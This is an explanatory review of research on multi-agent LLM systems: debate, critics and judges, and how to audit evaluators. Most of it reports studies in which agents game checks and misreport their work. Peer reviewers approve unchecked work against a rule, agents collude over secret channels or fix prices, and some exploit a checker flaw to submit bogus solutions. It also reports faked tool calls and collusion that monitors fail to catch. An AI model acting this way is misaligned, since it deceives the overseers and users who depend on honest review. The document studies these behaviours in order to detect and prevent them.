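Participants might have discounted the devil's advocate because they didn't know the advocate's real view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore varied whether participants knew that view and whether it matched the assigned position. They also measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed. According to Varol (2018), only sincere dissent improved either. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview on this research,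 suggests this may be because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. It adds that even a mistaken dissenter can free others to disagree, because a majority's power depends on unanimity.

These experiments measured how people think, not how often a judge reaches the right verdict, so they don't show that assigned debaters are useless. It is also unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model. The nearest equivalent is probably an agent that reached a different answer before it saw the others' answers. If the group contains one, a builder can ask it to defend its answer instead of telling another agent to pretend to disagree. That agent can draw on the reasoning behind its answer, while an appointed opponent has to invent an argument.

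### Choosing how the agents interact

Indirect evidence supports having agents first answer independently. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a vote among five separate first answers was right 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for one agent. After a private second look, the vote's accuracy rose to 77.35 per cent. The experiment did not include groups whose agents saw each other's answers from the start, so it did not measure how much independence itself contributed. Collecting separate answers takes little extra work if the builder already planned to use several agents, and saving them makes it possible to detect later collapses.

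Assigning sides to agents guarantees that someone disagrees. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges improved after reading debates with assigned sides, but most AI judges showed no clear gain. An assigned objection is not in itself evidence of a problem, so assigning sides makes most sense when the agents would otherwise all agree and a capable judge will examine their arguments. It is a bad idea for a group that decides by majority vote, because the votes would reflect the assignments.

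Hiding who wrote an answer might stop agents from deferring to a well-known model or a senior role. Hao and colleagues list anonymity among the remedies that other researchers have examined. Anonymity can't be a complete cure, since the agents in *The Cost of Consensus* saw their peers only as numbered team members and discussion still made many of them worse. Those agents did know which previous answer was their own. A stronger version would hide that too, though an agent may recognise its own reasoning.

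In direct tests, mixing different underlying models has had small and inconsistent effects. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, two Qwens and a Llama scored 73.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 72.1 for three Qwens, a difference well within chance on 1,000 questions. One Qwen and two Llamas did much better than three Llamas (70.4 against 65.2 per cent) but worse than three Qwens, so much of that gain may come from including a stronger model. Mixed pairs did worse than pairs of Qwens on both sets of questions. Wynn and colleagues saw a larger loss when one Llama joined two Mistral models. Mixing models is worth trying if their errors differ and the weaker ones can't outvote or sway the stronger ones.

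*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* recommends two or three rounds, because its agents deferred least in the first round and more as the discussion went on. It also recommends automatic stopping but did not test it. Stopping early would not have prevented most of the 253 collapses in Li, Liu and Yuen's main set of 6,925 discussions, since 149 of them began in the first round. Further rounds can also improve accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen's accuracy in mathematics rose in every round, while Ministral's fell from 27.7 to 18.3 per cent after the first exchange and recovered only slightly after the second. A fixed limit mainly controls the running cost, and the builder can set it by checking after which round the answers stop improving.

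## How agents that review each other come to approve unchecked work

Two agents that review each other's work may both gain by approving everything, whereas an agent that gives in to a peer usually gains nothing. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies this with a game in which two agents play ten episodes and remember all the earlier ones. Each episode has four steps.

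1. Each agent uses tools to complete a task of its own, such as analysing code or searching data. A raw log records every tool call.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, with nothing left out or summarised.
4. Both agents see their reward and learn which verdicts were right. Each then writes a private note to itself for later episodes.

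Five messages hold about 1,000 characters, but a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000. The complete log never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

Each correct verdict earns both agents 10 points, so their payoffs are shared rather than opposed. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept. *PROVE*, which reuses the game, reports collusion in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models, though never in the first episode.

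On ten of the task sequences, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Why accepting unseen work pays

Let p be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. Without the log, an agent can expect 10p points from accepting the work and 10(1 − p) from rejecting it, so accepting earns more points on average whenever p is above a half. In the runs for *PROVE*, p was about 0.87, so an agent could expect 8.7 points from accepting and 1.3 from rejecting. If both agents accepted, each could expect 17.4 points per episode from the two verdicts, compared with 2.6 if both rejected.

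Here an agent gains by accepting its partner's work no matter how the partner acts, so the two don't need to make a deal. In the earlier example of reviewers that swap roles, an agent lost by accepting in any single round, and only the prospect of later rounds could make accepting worthwhile.

Making the payoffs constant-sum would not by itself remove this incentive. Suppose each agent earned 10 points when its own verdict was right and lost 10 when its partner's verdict was right. The payoffs would add up to zero, but an agent without the log would still earn more on average by accepting whenever p is above a half. It would also gain by misleading its partner about its own work. A critic in a debate, by contrast, earns more when the judge rejects the work, so it has no reason to approve something it hasn't read.

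A builder might try to fix the game by adding a penalty for letting faulty work through. Suppose an acceptance without the log earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, where λ is the extra penalty. A rejection earns −1 if the work is correct and 1 if it is faulty. The average rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

and rejecting pays more only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

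The penalty has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95. As the agents get better at their tasks, the penalty applies less often, so it has to be larger to have the same effect. A builder would also need to know p, which differs between tasks and changes as the agents learn.

The formula suggests that more capable agents should collude more, but the results fit this only loosely. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5 per cent, and colluded in 82 per cent of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded slightly more often than Opus, although it solved only 83.5 per cent of tasks. Gemma solved 86 per cent and colluded least.

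### How agents talk themselves out of the rule

The agents usually begin by following the rule and rejecting the other agent's work, then learn that the work was correct. After this happened a few times, one agent wrote in its private note, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted the work.

This order of events was typical in the original runs, where 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting it next time in 63.8 per cent of cases after such a note, compared with 11.4 per cent after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 per cent and zero. These are correlations, so the note may cause the change or may only record a decision the agent would have made anyway.

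Some pairs do explicitly agree to accept unchecked work. Cahyono, who used a shorter version of the game, quotes a Gemini agent that proposed accepting whenever the conclusions seemed reasonable, since neither agent could send a full log. But only nine of the 45 colluding pairs in that study began with an agreement. In the other 36, one agent privately relaxed the rule first. In most of this collusion, then, each agent learns separately that breaking the rule benefits it, and the two end up not checking each other's work.

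### Paying for evidence

*PROVE* trains agents with a reward that depends on whether the reviewer received the complete log.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete log received, work correct** | 1 | −1 |
| **Complete log received, work faulty** | −1 | 1 |
| **Complete log not received** | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns more than accepting for any value of p, so the builder has no penalty to adjust. If the log can be sent, rejecting everything unseen is not the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns 1 instead of 0. To check whether the log arrived, a program cuts it into 50-character pieces and tests whether at least 99 per cent of them appear word for word in the messages.

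The experiment trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, some with room to send the log and some without. It changed only the training signal, so while they worked, the agents still saw the original game's reward, which favoured blind acceptance.

That signal also covered the steps leading up to a verdict. A message received the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it affects what the other agent can check and what it sends back. A private note received the reward of the agent's next verdict. The agent's work on its own task received 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. This task reward kept reviewing practice from making the agents worse at their own tasks. After four of the twelve rounds of training, agents trained without it solved 80.8 per cent of their tasks, compared with 86.7 per cent for agents trained with it, and colluded in 25.0 per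 cent of episodes, compared with 8.3 per cent.

After the full training, collusion over ten episodes fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent on task sequences held back for testing. The agents' success rate on their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 per cent.

The trained agents faced more pressure to give in than the untrained ones, because they kept rejecting and so learned 164 times that a rejection had been wrong, compared with 50 times. They responded with a note relaxing the rule in 32 per cent of these cases, compared with 78 per cent before training. Even after writing such a note, they accepted without the log in the next episode only 9 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent.

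A trained agent also rarely accepted work without the log when paired with an untrained partner, doing so in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. The partner didn't learn from this example and accepted work without the log in 69.0 per cent of its own verdicts. In six-episode tests, collusion stayed between 0 and 1.7 per cent when the experimenters reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit.

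An agent can follow the rule without being good at finding faults. Over all the test episodes, the share of faulty work that reviewers rejected rose with training from 25.0 to 70.4 per cent. Most of that improvement came from the half of the episodes that left no room for the log, where the right response was to reject everything and doing so took no skill. The published percentages imply that when the log could be sent, untrained agents rejected 8 of 26 pieces of faulty work and trained agents rejected 13 of 28.

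The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, such as approving code only after its tests have passed. It doesn't extend to rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, such as a rule for approving research plans. The agents must also be unable to forge the evidence. OpenAI's agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. To prevent forgery, *PROVE* suggests digitally signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not change.

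### What keeps the habit going

Builders who discover collusion in a running system may not be able to retrain the agents. They can more easily stop the reward, replace an agent, add a penalty, delete memories or make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono tested all five. The agents checked Python functions against their specifications and exchanged two rounds of messages, again with far too little room for the logs.

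For each of three models, the researchers saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents at the point where both agents had accepted each other's work for the second time. They then resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time, so every comparison starts from the same history. The table shows the percentage of the next four or five episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
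|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty of 10 points with audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
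| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only rewarded pairs began to collude. Once they had, stopping the reward made little difference, even when a notice announced the change. GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell to 56 per cent after the notice, but the fall was not consistent across its 15 histories. Also removing the instruction to maximise reward left the rate at 59 per cent.

Agents that keep approving after the reward is gone gain nothing by it, so their behaviour no longer fits the usual definition of collusion. Cahyono describes it as a convention that each agent sustains through the record of its own past. When the histories were cut off before the first joint acceptance and the rule was changed to allow summaries, nearly all the agents accepted immediately, although they had mostly rejected until then. This suggests that they were not merely repeating their past decisions.

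The unexplained penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted work without the complete log. This should have made rejection the better choice, but the agents had little chance to notice. When the work was correct, accepting it without the log earned 10 − 10 = 0 points, the same as rejecting it. Rejecting earned more only when the work was faulty, and an agent that always accepted never saw what it would have earned by rejecting. An audit message that named the violation worked much better for GPT-6-Luna, lowering collusion in all 15 histories, but it had only a modest effect on the other two models.

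After the reward stopped, a newcomer that replaced one of the agents never accepted unseen work, so the pair could no longer collude. But the remaining agent still accepted unseen work in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner had changed made no difference.

Replacing one agent is a weak remedy for collusion while the reward for it continues, because the newcomer often learns to collude too. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it formed again in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within that time, whether one agent or both were new. Using a different model for the newcomer did not reliably help, since collusion returned in 69 of 90 such runs.

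Wiping both agents' memories works, but it also destroys whatever else they have learned. Deleting only part of the memory worked for some models. The percentages below come from runs in which the reward had stopped without notice.

| Deleted from both memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26 | 99 | 100 |
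| Private notes | 66 | 100 | 90 |

Deleting the private notes had little effect, even though they usually came before an agent's first unsupported acceptance. Perhaps agents need the notes to begin accepting and can later rely on the rest of the record. For Gemini, deleting past messages reduced collusion to 22 per cent in pairs that had drifted into it, but left it at 96 per cent in pairs that had explicitly agreed to collude. Such an agreement may also survive in the reasons agents gave for their verdicts.

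The most reliable remedy was to remove the message limit so that the complete logs fit. For three episodes after this change, the experimenter also made one agent's work faulty. Among the reviewers that had previously colluded, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. Reviewers with wiped memories never accepted it. The colluding agents had apparently learned to accept summaries in place of complete logs, rather than to approve everything.

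This looks much better than the result for untrained agents in *PROVE*, who missed most faulty work even when the log could be sent. Their partners sent a complete log only half the time, whereas Cahyono notified both agents that they could now send one. Cahyono also planted the faults, while those in *PROVE* were the agents' own errors, which a copy of the same model is more likely to share. Repairing a check may therefore stop agents from skipping it without making them good at finding faults.

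All these results come from one game. The study selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer to collude may stop more easily. Agents kept full transcripts of past episodes, so the results may not hold for systems that store only summaries. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, collusion lasted only as long as the agents could remember episodes in which they had earned a reward.

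### Agents that compete

An experimenter could test the effect of opposed payoffs by running the same pair of agents on the same review task twice, once with shared payoffs and once with opposed ones, but no such experiment appears to have been published. The peer-review game shows what can happen when two agents share a reward, but not whether opposing their rewards would have prevented it. The closest evidence comes from games among three or more competitors.

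In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had four agents play a bluffing game called Liar's Bar. A player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge faces a growing risk of elimination. A challenge is like a reviewer's objection, because a claim is checked only if someone challenges it.

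Before some of the games, the experimenters offered an agent a tool to share with a partner of its choice. One tool was a private message channel. The other gave the pair strategic hints, including advice not to challenge each other. The experimenters told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and the agent was free to refuse it. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time.

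Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer of the channel or the hints that was described as unfair. When the description no longer mentioned unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel in 58 per cent of cases and the hints in 90 per cent, while Claude accepted the channel in 100 per cent and the hints in 49 per cent. A model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse the same tool under a blander description. Raising ethical concerns in the offer kept every larger model's acceptance of either tool to 16 per cent or less.

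The agents were willing to accept partly because they were instructed to maximise survival and points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints in 14 per cent of cases instead of 100 per cent, but it still always accepted the private channel.

Accepting a tool doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it to collude, so Zeng and Rudzicz also recorded complete games. After the private channel opened, the partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Nearly three quarters of their private messages contained promises not to challenge each other. The hints also reduced challenges, which is less surprising because they recommended challenging less.

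These games used four small, old models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Stronger models might keep such agreements better or betray them more skilfully. Either way, the result shows two players gaining at the expense of a third, which keeping the total payoff constant can't prevent, so it doesn't count against opposed payoffs between two agents.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price for the goods they sold, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents given a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Agents that could not communicate directly still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

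Agents that review each other compete, but their payoffs aren't constant-sum. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each item, and customers will buy 300 items at any price up to 20, always from the cheapest seller. If all three charge 20, they split the sales equally and each makes a profit of 1,000. A seller that cuts its price to 19 makes 2,700 in that round, but if the sellers then undercut each other until the price reaches 10, none of them makes a profit. They can all gain by keeping prices high because the customers pay the difference. Similarly, agents can all gain by approving each other's unchecked work, while the user who receives it is worse off.

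Agents may not need an agreement to match prices without communicating. Agents built on one model may each work out that undercutting will lead to a price war, and expect the others to reach the same conclusion. Anthropic reports the pricing experiment among other cases in which similar agents acted alike, including one in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of a software project the same name. Its account doesn't include the number of games or how high the prices went, so it is unclear how common or costly the behaviour was.

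### Plans that agents don't carry out

An agent may promise to help a partner and then fail to. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *COLOSSEUM*, using tasks such as moving patients between hospitals, assigning software jobs and scheduling meetings. All the agents were supposed to maximise a common reward. The experimenters gave two of them a secret channel and compared the results with groups that had only a public one.

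The researchers measured the agents' words and actions separately. An LLM judge scored the private messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. For actions, they calculated how much more each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair with the secret channel had an advantage if this missed reward was smaller for them than for the other agents.

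When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, the judge's score rose by at least one point for 15 of the 19 models, and the pair's advantage increased for 15 models. But the two measures were not positively correlated, so models whose agents talked most about colluding didn't generally gain the most. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents make plans in text but often don't act on them.

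A plan may fail because the agents coordinate badly or lack the power to carry it out. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage, while pairs of ordinary departments were less successful. In the software task, some attempts to persuade backfired because both partners went after the same desirable job.

The claim that agents also collude without any prompt to do so has weaker support. When pairs were given only a secret channel, they gained some advantage in 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce an increase in about half of the models if the channel had no effect. The judge's score rose by a point or more in only two. In one of the paper's example private messages, an agent just claims a task and advises its partner to pick another to avoid duplicating work. That is ordinary teamwork, and a second channel gives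 a pair more opportunity for it whether or not the channel is secret.

An auditor who reads only the agents' messages can be misled, because agents may discuss a plan and never act on it, or favour each other without saying anything suspicious.

### Agents that report cheating without a reward

In the Google DeepMind study *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, some agents reported cheats although nobody had asked them to or offered them a reward. This suggests that agents don't always need incentives, such as the deposits described earlier, to expose their peers. The study appeared on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express.

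One hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. Their instructions forbade cheating. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted solution. The first accepted solution to a problem closed it to everyone else.

After the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a flaw in the automatic checker. Others learned to exploit it from the library and from messages, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems had bogus solutions. Clark (2026) breaks down the agents as follows in *Import AI 472*.

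| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the trick despite the instructions | 9% |
| Hesitated or refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

The agents that changed their minds had seen others get credit for bogus solutions while honest work earned nothing. They concluded that the threat of rejection in their instructions was a bluff. As in the peer-review game, the system's actual rewards influenced them more than the stated rule did.

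The agents that raised the alarm warned others, filed bug reports and suggested repairs to the checker. Some stopped working in protest. But they may have been acting partly out of self-interest. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that one of them discovered the trick in the library after losing a difficult problem to another agent. Some demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems, which would have given honest agents another chance. Competition may therefore have pushed some agents to cheat and given others a reason to check their rivals' work. The study can't separate this motive from a general unwillingness to cheat, because it had no group of non-competing agents.

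The percentages come from a single run, although The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. The agents' complaints did not stop the cheating. Agents could not dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise its author, and nobody was reading the complaints during the run. DeepMind's researchers propose communication channels that people monitor and penalties that increase for repeated violations.

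A warning's effect may also depend on where it appears. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) describes experiments in which agents could see a record of their teammates' actions, including a cheat. A note in this record did not reduce cheating, but in another experiment an honest agent's warning in the team chat did. A builder who relies on agents to report each other should therefore send their warnings as messages to the agents still working, and should also give a person or program the power to withdraw approval from the reported work.

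## Testing whether the opposition holds

An evaluator that has stopped checking produces much the same long series of approvals as one that checks good work. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, observed this with Reflexion, a method in which a model judges its own answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. The smallest model in the study approved its own answer to all 300 questions, so it never tried again. The method still scored well for the compute it used, because it made only one attempt at each question. An auditor therefore has to test an evaluator on answers whose quality is already known.

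### Before the system runs

The auditor first measures the critic and the judge separately on labelled cases, meaning work already known to be sound or faulty. A critic that classifies these cases no better than the judge is unlikely to help, as Elasky and colleagues' failed pairs suggest. Every condition should use the same saved answers, since a difference between conditions may otherwise only reflect different answers.

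Approvals of wrong answers and rejections of right ones should be counted separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide how the critic affects each. When Elasky and colleagues showed judges only the proposer's answer, the 35B Qwen judge approved too many wrong answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many right ones. Adding the critic's first message cut Qwen's approval of wrong answers by 35 points. For Opus, it raised approval of right answers by 33 points, but also raised approval of wrong answers by 8.5 points.

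Next, the auditor plants faults and counts how many the evaluator misses. Because the evaluator may overlook the same kinds of errors as the proposer, the test set should include some of the proposer's past failures. For the date function, it might contain one version that counts the last day twice and another that treats 2100 as a leap year.

The test set also needs work without faults, because an evaluator that objects to everything would catch every fault. Repairing each faulty item and including both versions is a good way to provide this. If the evaluator objects to both versions equally often, its objections don't help the judge distinguish faulty work from sound work.

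Someone has to read a sample of transcripts to find out whether the judge checked anything, because verdict counts don't show this. Elasky and colleagues used a fixed list of questions, such as whether the judge worked through the problem itself or only cited the debaters. With 51 to 89 transcripts per condition, the margin of error was about 10 to 13 percentage points. Samples of this size are large enough to detect a judge that has largely stopped checking, but not a gradual decline.

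### Late in a long run

Agents that pass these tests at the start may fail them later. In Cahyono's peer-review game, before a pair first approved each other's work, the record contained an average of 2.1 rejections for DeepSeek, 5.5 for GPT-6-Luna and 8.3 for Gemini. A test in the first episode would have found little wrong with any of them. The auditor should therefore repeat the tests with new items after the agents have worked together for as long as they normally would, with their memories intact.

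Fresh agents should take the same late test for comparison. Cahyono also tried two market games, but even fresh agents didn't compete in them, so there was no way to tell whether experienced agents had kept a habit or were doing what any agent would do.

The auditor can then save the agents' state and resume copies of it with a different partner, a different model or an empty memory. The auditor needs to count each agent's verdicts separately, because replacing one agent can end a pair's collusion while the other keeps approving work it hasn't seen. The result also depends on which model the newcomer uses. When the reward continued and the remaining agent was Gemini, collusion returned within five episodes in all 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer, but in only 7 of 15 with a GPT-6-Luna newcomer. The first verdicts after a swap are the best evidence of existing habits, because the newcomer hasn't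 yet learned from the reward.

If the agents are still in training, the auditor should also pit earlier saved versions of each role against later versions of the other, as Kenton and colleagues did.

### What approval rates and win rates hide

Suppose a judge reviews 200 proposals, of which 140 are sound, and accepts 140. It may have accepted exactly the sound ones, or it may have accepted 98 sound and 42 faulty ones, which is 70 per cent of each kind, so that its verdicts are unrelated to quality. The proposer wins 70 per cent of the time in both cases. The win rate can therefore stay steady while the judge gets worse, and in self-play a steady rate doesn't show whether either side is still learning. Agreement between evaluators is no better evidence, because two evaluators that approve everything always agree.

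The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts match the true quality of the proposals. It uses four counts: sound proposals accepted (TP), faulty ones rejected (TN), faulty ones accepted (FP) and sound ones rejected (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. If the judge accepts everything, the formula divides by zero, and the usual convention is to record 0.

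In an example with invented numbers, 140 of 200 proposals are sound and 60 are faulty. The auditor tests the judge early and late in training.

| | Sound accepted | Faulty accepted | All accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 130 of 140 | 24 of 60 | 77% | 83% | 0.58 |
| **Late** | 138 of 140 | 48 of 60 | 93% | 75% | 0.33 |

The early coefficient is (130 × 36 − 24 × 10) / √(154 × 140 × 60 × 46), or 4,440 / 7,714. The late one is (138 × 12 − 48 × 2) / √(186 × 140 × 60 × 14), or 1,560 / 4,677. The share of sound proposals hasn't changed, and the judge now accepts twice as many faulty ones, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate might conclude that the proposer had improved a great deal.

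The coefficient also falls when a critic fools the judge into rejecting sound work. If the judge accepted only 60 sound and 10 faulty proposals, the coefficient would be 0.25. Kenton and colleagues chose it partly because it responds to errors in both directions, and they measured reward hacking by the fall in the coefficient. They summed the four counts over several neighbouring training steps before applying the formula, which gives a steadier figure than averaging the coefficients of small batches.

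They also suggest that how fast the coefficient falls may matter more than its level. Their weakened judge's coefficient started lower than the normal judge's but fell at a similar rate, which could explain why the weakened judge did nearly as well once it saw a rebuttal.

An auditor has to keep the same mix of sound and faulty work in every test. If the early judge in the example behaved the same way but only 20 of the 200 proposals were faulty, its coefficient would be 0.48 instead of 0.58.

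### How many planted faults are enough

If an evaluator misses a fraction p of all faults, the chance that it catches all of n independent planted faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 60 and p = 4.9 per cent, that chance is 5 per cent. An evaluator that catches all 60 may therefore still miss about one fault in 20, and the auditor can rule out only higher miss rates with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 planted faults without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to false objections to sound work.

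Cahyono's experienced reviewers missed none of the 45 planted faults with each of two models and 2 of 45 with the third. If the cases were independent, the true miss rates could be as high as 6 and 13 per cent respectively. But the 45 cases came from 15 pairs, each tested three times. If each pair always behaves the same way, there are only 15 independent observations, and with zero misses in 15 the true rate could be as high as 18 per cent. For this reason, Cahyono calculated the confidence intervals for collusion rates from pairs rather than episodes. An auditor likewise learns less from ten reviews of the same faulty function than from one review of each of ten different functions.

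An auditor needs about 140 different faults at each of two points in time to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the miss rate has risen from 5 to 15 per cent. A comparison of two designs on the same day is more precise if both are given the same items. Mirzaei estimates that using different items would widen the margin of error by a factor of about √2, which would take twice as many items to offset.

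### From symptom to cause

A missed fault can result from a joint surplus, deference, shared error or judge hacking, and each needs a different fix. The table lists a test for each common symptom.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator rejected unseen work early in the run but now approves it | Joint surplus | Run fresh pairs with and without the reward for approval. Only the rewarded pairs should start approving unseen work. |
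| The evaluator reports a fault, then withdraws the report after the proposer replies | Deference | Record its verdict before and after the reply, and also try a reply that contains no argument. |
| Several evaluators miss the same faults, even when they work alone and earn nothing by approving | Shared error | Use an unrelated model, or run the work and compare the result with a known answer. |
| Acceptance rises while the MCC falls | Judge hacking by the proposer | Have another model restate the solution without comments or emphasis. The judge should then accept fewer faulty solutions. |
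| The judge rejects more and more sound work as critiques become longer or more forceful | Judge hacking by the critic | Reduce each critique to its checkable claims. The judge should then accept more sound work. |

The test with the evaluator working alone should come first, because an evaluator must be able to find a fault by itself before it can yield to the proposer about it. If an unrelated model also misses the fault, the fault may be hard to find. Several causes can be present at once. For example, if a pair has drifted into approving unseen work for the reward, the two agents may also share blind spots, so removing the reward may not be enough.

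### What the tests can miss

An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. Cahyono's reviewers, for example, had just received a notice that complete logs could now be sent, which may have made them more careful. Auditors can reduce this risk by mixing planted faults into ordinary work, unannounced and in the same format. They should also keep the test items out of training, since agents rewarded for finding them might learn what a planted fault looks like.

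Transcripts may not show that agents are coordinating. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reports that agents in one environment mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. It also reports that classifiers using the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) detected collusion almost perfectly in a card game where LLM monitors given no examples failed.

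Such classifiers may have learned to recognise the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so, because only the colluders in their training data had been given that instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published method could not tell these refusers from colluders. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluder gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen refuser, was 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained to separate the two groups scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction and the accompanying note about refusing.

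The decision to collude is partly detectable. Mohsin and Rahman also let agents with identical prompts choose whether to collude, and trained a classifier on those choices. It scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent of non-colluding episodes, it caught 45 per cent of attempts. Reading the discussion was much less effective, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's goal before the vote. Even a monitor with access to every agent's public position caught only 5 per cent of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

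These results suggest that an auditor testing any collusion monitor should include agents that were asked to collude and refused, and should record the monitor's score before the outcome is known. A simple rule that looked for votes in favour of the colluders' option scored 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

Agents may also behave differently when they know about the monitor. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment in which a classifier with a fixed alarm threshold caught fewer colluders after they were warned about it, although its AUROC barely changed. An auditor who looked only at the AUROC would have missed the drop in detection.

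### What the same computation could buy

A critic uses computation that could have gone to the proposer or the judge. The simplest alternative is to ask one model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. Mirzaei compared this repeated sampling with methods that included self-criticism, choosing among several attempts, and multi-agent discussion. The study counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and compared each method with repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens.

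The tests used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse, although only two of those results held after a correction for all 36 tests. In one comparison, a model generated eight answers and then picked the one it judged best. For the smallest model, taking the most common of the same eight answers was more accurate, by 8.0 points on one set and 11.3 on the other. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was 2 points or less and could have been due to chance. Rewriting answers after self-criticism was still 3.6 to 10.1 points worse at that size.

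These models are small and old, and none of the methods had opposed payoffs or a separate judge. The results give more reason for caution about self-criticism than about critics in general.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with groups of agents on questions that require combining several facts, giving each group as a whole the same number of reasoning tokens as the single agent. One group held a debate in which two agents answered, criticised each other and passed everything to a third. Except at the smallest budget, the single agent performed best or statistically tied for best. The test for a tie was lenient because any two systems with overlapping confidence intervals counted as tied. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 tokens, for instance, debate scored 66.0 per cent on one set of questions and the single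 agent scored 60.0, which counted as a tie. The Gemini comparisons are also less exact because the single agent's visible reasoning often stopped well short of its budget.

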